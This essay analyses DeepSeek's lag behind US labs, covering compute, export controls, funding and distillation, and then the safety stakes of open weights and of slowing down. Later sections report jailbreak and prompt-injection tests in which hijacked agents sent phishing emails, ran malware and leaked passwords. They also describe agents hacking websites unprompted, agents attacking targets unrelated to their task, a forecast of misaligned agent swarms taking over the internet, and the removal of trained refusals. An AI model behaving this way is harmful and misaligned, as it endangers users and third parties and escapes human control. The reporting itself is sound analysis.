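It costs less to match a leading model later than to build it first. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company that waits six months needs about 40% less compute than the leader did to reach the same level. It can also save compute by skipping experiments that failed for the leader.

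DeepSeek also loses little in sales by being late. According to the investor transcript, Liang thinks that with today's technology, demand, not compute, limits sales to businesses. DeepSeek has no sales staff, but customers come anyway. The company recovers the price of its equipment in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. A firm that earns this much on a model somewhat behind the best has no urgent commercial reason to pay for the best.

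A low profile may also protect the company from further US sanctions and from rivalries at home. Liang said he did not want DeepSeek to become the rival of any internet company, large or small.

The best evidence that the gap is chosen is that DeepSeek long turned down money. Liang used to follow a principle that Sinocism translates as "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". After R1's success in January 2025, he could have raised billions and spent them on chips. He waited more than a year, and told investors in May 2026 that the company had had rather little compute in 2025. Presumably he wanted to keep investors from pushing his researchers towards products. So he chose to go without the money, and the lag was a side effect he was willing to accept.

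### The case for an imposed gap

Liang attributed the gap to a shortage of computing power. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Zhang quotes him as saying. He thought the shortage even explained differences in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less.

The transcript gives these figures:

| Quantity | Liang's figure, May 2026 |
|---|---|
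| DeepSeek's compute compared with the US | About one-twentieth |
| Chips DeepSeek had | Equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series |
| Active parameters of the largest American models | About 800 billion |
| Active parameters of the largest Chinese models | Tens of billions |
| Chips needed to train an 800-billion model | 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s |
| Huawei 950s allocated to DeepSeek | 16,000 |

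The H series is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and the GB300 is a much newer product. Most of DeepSeek's 20,000 had arrived in the previous month or two, and Liang expected more large deliveries, nearly all from Nvidia.

He counted four Huawei 950s as one of Nvidia's newer GB300s, so Huawei's allocation was worth about 4,000 GB300s. That was enough to train a model of the current generation but not the next. He said he was buying the Huawei chips mostly to help Huawei get its software right.

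Liang therefore ruled out competing at 800 billion active parameters for now. He said DeepSeek could force through such a training run but could not do the research that should precede it. The company would first do as well as possible with tens of billions of active parameters, then move to about 150 billion. Training at that size could start at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

If the gap is imposed, DeepSeek would lead, or at least try to, with enough chips. Its founder's statement to investors that only a lack of compute was stopping the company from scaling supports this view.

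### Checking Liang's figures

American companies don't publish their parameter counts, so 800 billion is Liang's guess. His estimate of the chips needed to train such a model is easier to check. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

6 × active parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on, say, 50 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A GB300 can do at most roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 35% of that maximum. At that rate, 50,000 of them would finish in about nine weeks, a normal length for a big run, so Liang's figure is plausible.

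An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek would need around 13 months to train the 800-billion model on 20,000 H100s, with no chips left over for experiments or customers. A model with 50 billion active parameters would take 25 days on the same chips.

The one-twentieth figure seems to overstate DeepSeek's computing capacity relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company had ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so DeepSeek's 20,000 H100s would use about 28 megawatts. That makes OpenAI's capacity nearly 70 times as large, even before allowing for its newer chips, which do more work per watt. But Liang may have been comparing only the compute used to develop models. OpenAI needs much of its capacity to serve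 customers, so one-twentieth could be about right for development.

But plenty of chips have reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises data from the research firm of that name, which counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips there. Depending on the generation, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, and DeepSeek's 20,000 would be 2 or 3% of the total. Liang said that the big internet companies were getting more than 100,000 chips from Huawei, compared with 16,000 for DeepSeek. If the export controls alone explained DeepSeek's position, its Chinese competitors should have been about as short of chips as it was. In May, Liang named a lack of capital as the other cause, although he had told Yu in 2024 that the problem was the chip embargo and had never been money.

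He blamed chips for only part of the gap. Asked about high-quality training data, he said the limit was time, because Chinese labs had begun serious work on it only about six months earlier and could not expand faster with more money or hardware. He expected the problem to take about a year to fix.

### The export controls in December 2026

The US has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed this policy slightly, agreeing to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best.

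Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Commerce Department closed most of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

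Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of the similar H800 to train V3, so even its 2024 flagship would have needed a cluster well above the limit. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several of them.

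Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips sold there end up elsewhere.

The rule quickly had large effects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. It suggests that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them in data centres abroad.

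The ban on renting probably hurts DeepSeek less than its larger competitors, since Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters. The licences for the five countries could matter more if they reduce the number of chips that traders bring into China. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek can buy some 不合规 (non-compliant) chips, while the big internet companies need Huawei more. He presumably meant Nvidia chips that the US restricts. One phrase in an unconfirmed transcript is poor evidence that DeepSeek broke any law, but if the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's chip supply depends on how well the US enforces its rules.

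### The funding rounds

DeepSeek's first funding round valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang and Tencent invested, as did the battery maker CATL, which put in 5 billion yuan. NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital put in 3 billion each, and a national AI fund put in 1 billion.

The pause in July was short. By the autumn DeepSeek's target for the second round was 50 billion yuan, and in October investors' demand pushed it to 100 billion and then to 105.5 billion, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The company has not announced the amount. Registration records show that the new investors hold 17.3% of a company valued at about 615.5 billion yuan. That stake is worth about 106 billion, which is consistent with the reported amount.

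| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount | Over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation including the new money | About 418 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan, including its chairman's share |

The second round brought in companies that could help with the chip shortage. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) lists nearly 30 investors, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and CXMT, which makes memory chips. The state also became a much larger owner. 钛媒体 put the share of state capital in the second round at 27%, whereas the national fund contributed about 2% of the first. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of these backers as among China's most powerful state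 institutions. The Chinese state wants the country to catch up with the US in AI, so it is unlikely to have invested on the understanding that DeepSeek would stay behind.

### What the money can buy

The money is for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, with compute as the priority, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The largest known project is the data centre in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, ten times the allocation Liang described in May. It adds that the chips would fill only part of the site and that DeepSeek currently plans to use them to answer users' requests, not for training.

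AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) estimates the value of the order at about $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. This outside estimate allows a rough check on Liang's claim that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train an 800-billion model even if it spent the entire first round. He said training would take 200,000 Huawei chips, which would cost $3.2 billion at that price, less than half the round. Buildings, power supply, networking and prior research would add a lot to that, and Liang also said DeepSeek couldn't afford to run such a model after training it. Still, his claim seems exaggerated if it was only about the price of chips.

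Since the second round, money is no longer the main limit. At $16,000 each, $15.8 billion would pay for nearly a million Huawei chips, but Huawei can't make that many. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that shortages of parts such as high-end memory will limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands this year for all customers. DeepSeek wanted to buy more than Huawei could supply, and even the existing order may take over a year to fill.

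Liang had expected DeepSeek to have trouble spending its money. In May he told investors that its purchasing department would have done superbly if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. Five months later, DeepSeek had raised more than 150 billion yuan.

Huawei's chips are not yet a full replacement for Nvidia's. DeepSeek has tried to train earlier models on them but still relies on Nvidia for training, according to Сизов. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a Huawei-led team carried out the later stages of training on that model with 1,000 older Ascend chips, but the first stage usually takes far more chips. Running finished models on Huawei hardware is further along. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses for this and said its own operations had proved that the chips were adequate,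 according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They think the two companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Liang expected Huawei's production to remain the bottleneck through 2028, though probably not five years from now.

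### From a compute gap to a time lag

A simple model shows how far behind a lab should be if compute is the only difference. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability *f*-fold every year. The leader reaches some ability today by using all its compute. A follower with one *R*th as much must wait until the requirement has fallen *R*-fold, which takes

lag = ln *R* / ln *f* years.

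If *f* is 10, for example, a lab with a tenth of the compute is a year behind and a lab with a hundredth is two years behind.

This assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed while it waits, but both labs keep buying chips. If both multiply their compute by *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's old level sooner, and the lag becomes ln *R* / ln (*fg*). OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, so *g* = 3 is a reasonable value. The table uses Liang's figure of one-twentieth, so *R* = 20.

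| Yearly fall in compute needed (*f*) | Lag, fixed compute | Lag, both labs tripling compute yearly | Compute gap that gives a six-month lag, fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33 months | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 16 months | 11 months | 3.2-fold |
| 13-fold | 14 months | 10 months | 3.6-fold |

The 13-fold rate, Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026, measures how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. That is mainly the cost of running a model, which can fall without training getting cheaper. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was for training. Its halving time of eight months makes *f* about 2.8, and its range of 5 to 14 months puts *f* between 1.8 and 5.3. The 2024 estimate used models released up to 2023, before reasoning models, so the rate today may well be higher.

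Liang's numbers fit the model fairly well. A twentieth of the compute and a lag of one to two years imply an *f* between 4.5 and 20 if compute is fixed. The measured lags don't fit, because they would require faster progress in training than anyone has measured. CAISI's estimate of eight months, the longest for V4-Pro, would require an *f* of about 90 with fixed compute, or 30 if both labs triple theirs. A six-month lag would require 400 with fixed compute, or 130 with tripling.

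So DeepSeek is closer to the American companies than its compute would predict, especially if the true compute ratio is closer to 70 than 20. This is probably partly because they differ less in the compute behind each released model than in total compute. American companies have many more customers to serve and spread their research over more projects. Benchmarks may also overstate how close DeepSeek is by missing some of what larger models do better.

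The model also assumes that the follower gets every efficient method immediately. American companies now keep most of theirs secret, which should make the real lag longer. The model leaves out data, staff skill, the follower's own inventions and anything the follower learns from the leader's products. Most of these can shorten the lag, and DeepSeek has used several of them.

### How DeepSeek gets closer than its chips allow

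DeepSeek's own inventions help it a lot. Liang told investors that efficiency mattered more to DeepSeek than to a large company, which can solve a problem by adding hardware. The less computing power each calculation takes, the larger the model DeepSeek can train. TileLang also helps, because engineers can write chip software in it quickly without Nvidia's tools. Liang put the loss in speed at only 1 to 2%.

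Published research helps a lab with few chips the most, because the lab can skip the experiments needed to find a method. Other Chinese labs publish a lot, and their hardware and problems are similar to DeepSeek's.

Distillation is the disputed method. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade answers from the model it is training. Either way, the developer benefits from training that someone else paid for.

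In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms by distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out its reasoning step by step and grade answers against set criteria.

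That number would be negligible in the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens, but it is large enough to matter later. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one stage of R1's training, so 150,000 good ones from a stronger model could have helped substantially. They can't account for much of V4's ability on their own. Anthropic also had reasons to emphasize its findings. It competes with these companies, and it presented distillation as an argument for export controls, which it supports.

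DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model, V3, had been trained on web pages containing a good deal of text from those models. That is a fair answer about R1, but it predates Anthropic's accusation and doesn't cover Claude.

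Distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. DeepSeek has to wait until it can access the stronger model, then collect its answers and train on them, and by then the leader has developed something better. If American companies hold back their best models for longer, DeepSeek will have to wait longer too.

### Whether AI research widens the gap

AI tools for research could make the compute gap matter more. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and so do the experiments they propose. A company with 20 times as many chips can run 20 times as many of both.

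Suppose these tools double the leader's pace and do nothing for a follower six months behind. Over the next year, the follower takes six months to reach the leader's starting point and another six to make the progress the leader made in its first three, so the lag grows to nine months. If the follower's pace instead rises by 50%, the lag is still six months after one year but nine after two.

There are limits to this. Twenty times as many researchers don't make discoveries 20 times as fast, because many will try the same things. The follower can also use the best open-weight model from any developer, not just its own. Moonshot's latest was about two months behind the closed models when its weights came out, so DeepSeek's AI researchers could be nearly as good as American ones, though far fewer. AI agents also help with copying, because rebuilding a method that is known to work is a well-defined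 task, the kind they do best.

The gap will probably widen if experiments are the bottleneck in AI research and stay about the same if ideas are. Liang believes that ideas are the bottleneck for continual learning. For everything else, he told investors the opposite, that larger models work better and that DeepSeek has nowhere near enough chips to find out at what size this stops being true. By his own account, he should expect DeepSeek to fall further behind on most things unless it gets more compute.

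### What would separate the two explanations

DeepSeek's chip buying is the best evidence that the gap is imposed. Liang told investors he would gladly spend all the company's money on chips within six months and pay a premium for them. He said money in the bank earned about 2%, while a chip paid for itself in ten months. DeepSeek also asked Huawei for more chips than Huawei could make. A company trying to stay six months behind would instead have to pass up chips it could afford.

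But buying chips doesn't prove that DeepSeek is trying to lead. If the American companies triple their compute every year, DeepSeek has to triple its own just to keep the same ratio. On Liang's conversion, the 160,000 Huawei chips equal 40,000 GB300s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. They would take DeepSeek from the equivalent of 20,000 H100s to 120,000, a sixfold increase over more than a year, not counting the Nvidia chips it was expecting. This is probably more than it needs to keep pace. But the Huawei chips are for serving users, so they would speed up research only by freeing Nvidia chips for it.

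The fundraising also suggests a constraint, though a little less strongly. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026), Bloomberg linked the second round to competition with the leading US labs. A company comfortable in second place would not have needed to raise twice as much four months after its first round, when it was already struggling to spend that money on chips. But DeepSeek may have raised more simply because investors were eager and a higher valuation helps to keep staff. Its hiring is even weaker evidence of a constraint.

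DeepSeek's releases show no sign of deliberate delay. Liang described the V4 that DeepSeek released in April as still rather rough, and a company that was deliberately waiting would have finished it first.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek chose the gap. Liang went without outside money for three years, leaves half of his employees' time free and put little effort into post-training until 2026. He knew that the US companies were ahead and could have reduced the lag by deciding differently on any of these. But he changed his mind about outside money and post-training in 2026, so his earlier decisions better explain why DeepSeek is behind than what it wants now.

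The clearest test will come when DeepSeek has enough chips to train the model Liang described, with 150 billion active parameters. V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion when generating text, so the size of the coming V4.1-Pro will be an early clue. If DeepSeek starts training the larger model as soon as it can, a lack of chips was holding it back. If the Inner Mongolia site's capacity goes to serving paying customers while the models stay small, McCarty's word "content" will seem much more accurate than it does now.

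## What a close follower means for safety and for slowing down

Even six months behind, DeepSeek could cause harm because it gives its models away. An ability that a US company keeps behind safeguards can be on anyone's computer months later. US companies that want to slow down also have to consider who would catch up.

McCarty's notes are discouraging about safety. His hosts told him that DeepSeek did no red teaming, that they worried about job losses, not an AI takeover, and that Chinese rules applied to services, not models. The remarks about jobs and rules are well supported, but the one about red teaming is harder to judge.

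### Red teaming

The R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 came with a safety report. DeepSeek's researchers had tested R1 on public safety benchmarks, on their own set of questions, and against a large collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Most definitions of red teaming would include the jailbreak tests. The researchers rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and found that jailbreaks made harmful answers much more common.

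But R1 had been public for eight months by then. The paper DeepSeek posted with the model in January had no such report, and the researchers added the safety material during peer review. McCarty's hosts said DeepSeek doesn't attack its models before releasing them, and material added after the release doesn't prove them wrong.

If they were right, DeepSeek was breaking a voluntary promise. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, which include red teaming.

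*DeepSeek-V4* has sections on how well the models write Chinese, search, do office work and write code, but its table of contents lists none on safety. DeepSeek may have run safety tests that it didn't publish. McCarty's hosts, who managed data and infrastructure, may only have meant that the company had no team for this work.

The release policy DeepSeek adopted in December 2026 should make the denial out of date, because the company can't apply the policy without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

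Outsiders have found DeepSeek's older models easy to misuse. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested three of them against four US models in 2025. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that even the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords.

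The summary is openly political, quoting the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", but bias would hardly explain a difference between 94% and 8%. Openness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because one of the four US models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. The results are more than a year old, though, and CAISI published no jailbreak or hijacking results for V4-Pro, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has improved.

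### Jobs, takeover and the rules

The worry about jobs matches what DeepSeek staff have said in public. Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years.

Chinese engineers may also be dealing with loss of control without calling it that. A developer who trained agents at one of the labs told the China Chatbot writer that the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. An agent that hacks a website without being asked to is a small example of what American researchers fear on a larger scale. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work.

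McCarty's hosts described the rules correctly. China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China and exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A company that runs a chatbot has to register it and pass a security assessment. The accompanying technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as politics, discrimination and privacy. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot, so it must do some testing of this kind, and its managers presumably didn't count that as red teaming.

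The labs also need permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China to operate their models there. The China Chatbot writer heard in one conversation that the regulator was fairly hands-off for now, and companies seemed to assume they should do as much as they could before officials stepped in. The regulator has since issued guidance on agents. But rules for services in China don't apply to someone who downloads V4 and runs it in another country.

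### Dangerous abilities after a lag

Suppose a US company builds a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, ban users who misuse it, and withdraw it if these measures fail. If DeepSeek matches the model six months later and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can avoid all these controls.

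The model's refusals are trained into its weights, but users can remove them with further training, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in the R1 paper. Filters are even easier to avoid. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 was much safer when a separate system checked each conversation, but anyone who runs a private copy can leave that system out.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027. With a six-month lag, open-weight models would have similar abilities between September 2027 and March 2028. The forecast is one executive's guess. If it is right, many more people could attempt such a takeover once they can download the models, though a large swarm would also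 need a lot of chips.

DeepSeek's models were not at that level in 2026. In CAISI's hacking test, V4-Pro only matched OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and was far behind GPT-5.5. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, as Barry estimated, they should have reached GPT-5.5's level by about the end of the year.

DeepSeek's release policy reduces the danger less than one might expect, because its tiers depend on what other models can already do. A company six months behind will seldom reach the global frontier, where the strictest tier begins, so most of its flagships would fall into the middle tier. The threshold for restricting a model also rises as other companies release theirs. Once Moonshot or anyone else has published a model that is better at hacking, the policy lets DeepSeek freely release one that is nearly as good. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm one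 more model adds, but several companies following the same rule could together release something that none would have released alone.

The China Chatbot writer could not find out whether a Chinese lab would publish a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos, but gathered from private conversations on the tour that people saw a problem with such a model falling into the wrong hands. According to ChinaTalk, Liang seemed to assume throughout the investor meeting that future AI, eventually including AGI, would be open.

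The lag gives defenders time, but whether six months is enough depends on which dangerous ability they are defending against. If a US company lets software makers use its model first, they can find and repair flaws before an open-weight equivalent appears. Six months is plenty for a web browser, which updates itself, but much too short for a hospital or factory that runs the same old software for years. Preparing for a new biological weapon could take even longer.

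Publishing a model's weights also helps with safety, because outsiders can test the model without depending on the developer for access, as they must with a closed model. CAISI, for example, could run V4-Pro on cloud machines and check DeepSeek's published results. Open models are cheap, too, and leave their users less dependent on one company.

Some Chinese officials and company staff call open models a gift to developing countries. The China Chatbot writer interviewed 24 people in Southeast Asia, and most were glad to have cheap AI but didn't much care whether it was open or closed. Their answers weaken the political argument for open weights, but not the practical ones.

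The problem would remain if only DeepSeek became more careful, since Moonshot and Z.ai also publish strong models. A longer lag would help only if all of them fell further behind.

### Can the leaders spend their lead?

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

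According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead.

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and cuts its pace by a fraction *c*, while the follower continues as before. The gap then shrinks by *c* months every month and closes after *L*/*c* months, when the leader has given up *L* months of progress. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader six extra months, whether it stops completely for half a year or works at half speed for a year.

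But the follower may not carry on as before. Suppose a share *d* of its progress comes from the leader and falls in proportion when the leader slows. The follower then slows by *cd*, and the gap shrinks by only *c*(1 − *d*) months every month. By the time it has gone, the leader has gained

extra time = *L* / (1 − *d*) months.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Extra time from a 6-month lead | Extra time from a 12-month lead |
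|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| All | No limit | No limit |

Digg's headline would put DeepSeek in the bottom row, where the leader can take as long as it likes. A company that is behind, but not on purpose, belongs in a higher row.

Amodei estimates in his second essay that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With a six-month lead, US companies could gain the year he wants only if at least half of Chinese progress depended on them. To gain two years, at least three quarters of Chinese progress would have to depend on them.

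Nobody has measured this share, but it is clearly above zero. Chinese labs learn from American releases, and Anthropic accuses several of distilling its models. Some also build their models with American tools. China Chatbot reports meeting technicians who used Claude Code, although the service is blocked in China.

DeepSeek also developed its efficient methods largely by itself, and it is buying every chip it can get. The word "distillation" can mislead, because the teachers can be DeepSeek's own models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling them into one.

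The formula probably has the dependence taking effect too early. When the American companies stopped, a company six months behind would still have six months of their work to copy. The lack of new American work would slow it mainly once it had nearly caught up. So the dependence would do little to stop DeepSeek from catching up, but it could make overtaking much slower. That is some comfort to Amodei, who is mostly worried about Chinese companies pulling ahead.

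### Who is the closest follower?

The closest follower of any one US company is another US company. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would pass it long before DeepSeek did. The gap with China would limit how long a slowdown could last only if all the leading US companies slowed down together.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by September, argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

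DeepSeek may not be the most important Chinese company to watch, since Moonshot has recently had the stronger open-weight model. If DeepSeek were content to stay behind, US companies would gain no time from it unless Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and the other Chinese developers were also content to do so.

### How bad would it be to lose the lead?

The argument also assumes that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever goes wrong when US companies hurry. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that US companies are "carefully preventing", and thinks that even if nothing went wrong, AI-driven drones and similar weapons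 could let China dominate democracies militarily.

DeepSeek's record on jailbreaks gives some support to the idea that it is less careful. But jailbreaks are a form of misuse, which is a separate problem from alignment, or how a model behaves when no one is misusing it. The American record on alignment isn't reassuring either. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

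Bauschard accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in AI becomes military domination. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories to build drones. A lead of a few months might also vanish with the next release. He adds that a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or US companies before the lead became permanent.

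This objection is strongest for small leads in ordinary abilities. If DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI at office work, it would matter little. The objection is weaker if AI can soon do most AI research, because then a lead of a few months might grow quickly instead of vanishing. Amodei expects something like that, which explains both why he takes the lead so seriously and why he wants to slow down.

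### What Anthropic's delay was worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but says that companies need to slow down. Anthropic has made a small test of this by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Security also matters for the lead, because if somebody stole the weights and passed them to a Chinese lab, the lag would drop to zero.

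Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic had lost all six weeks, it would have used up 23% of a six-month lead over China, or 12% of a twelve-month lead.

The real loss was probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than 2% of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods, and the model they start training in January will benefit from them.

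The AI Futures Project expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. Lifland gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
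|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

If Chinese companies kept their own pace, the longer waiting period would use up most of a six-month lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A twelve-month lead would easily cover it. So the uncertainty about the size of the gap matters a lot for the law Amodei wants, though it hardly matters for Anthropic's six weeks.

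Some critics think all this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the second. He thinks the driver has to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the danger point. Fourteen days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

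In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was doing more than delaying one training run, for example by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimate of two to three days doesn't include this.

### Lengthening the lead or making a deal

If the lead is too short, the US can try to make it longer. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that there are other ways to hold China back and that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

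Lifland doesn't think a longer lead would be enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that no plausible lead over China is that long. Its members would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

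A deal would be easier if Chinese companies wanted to stay in second place, but *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes the opposite. It argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind, so the US should threaten to throttle trade to get one that binds both sides. This is a problem for Amodei's combination of safety talks and export controls, because the controls lengthen the American lead and also make a slowdown look like a way to preserve it.

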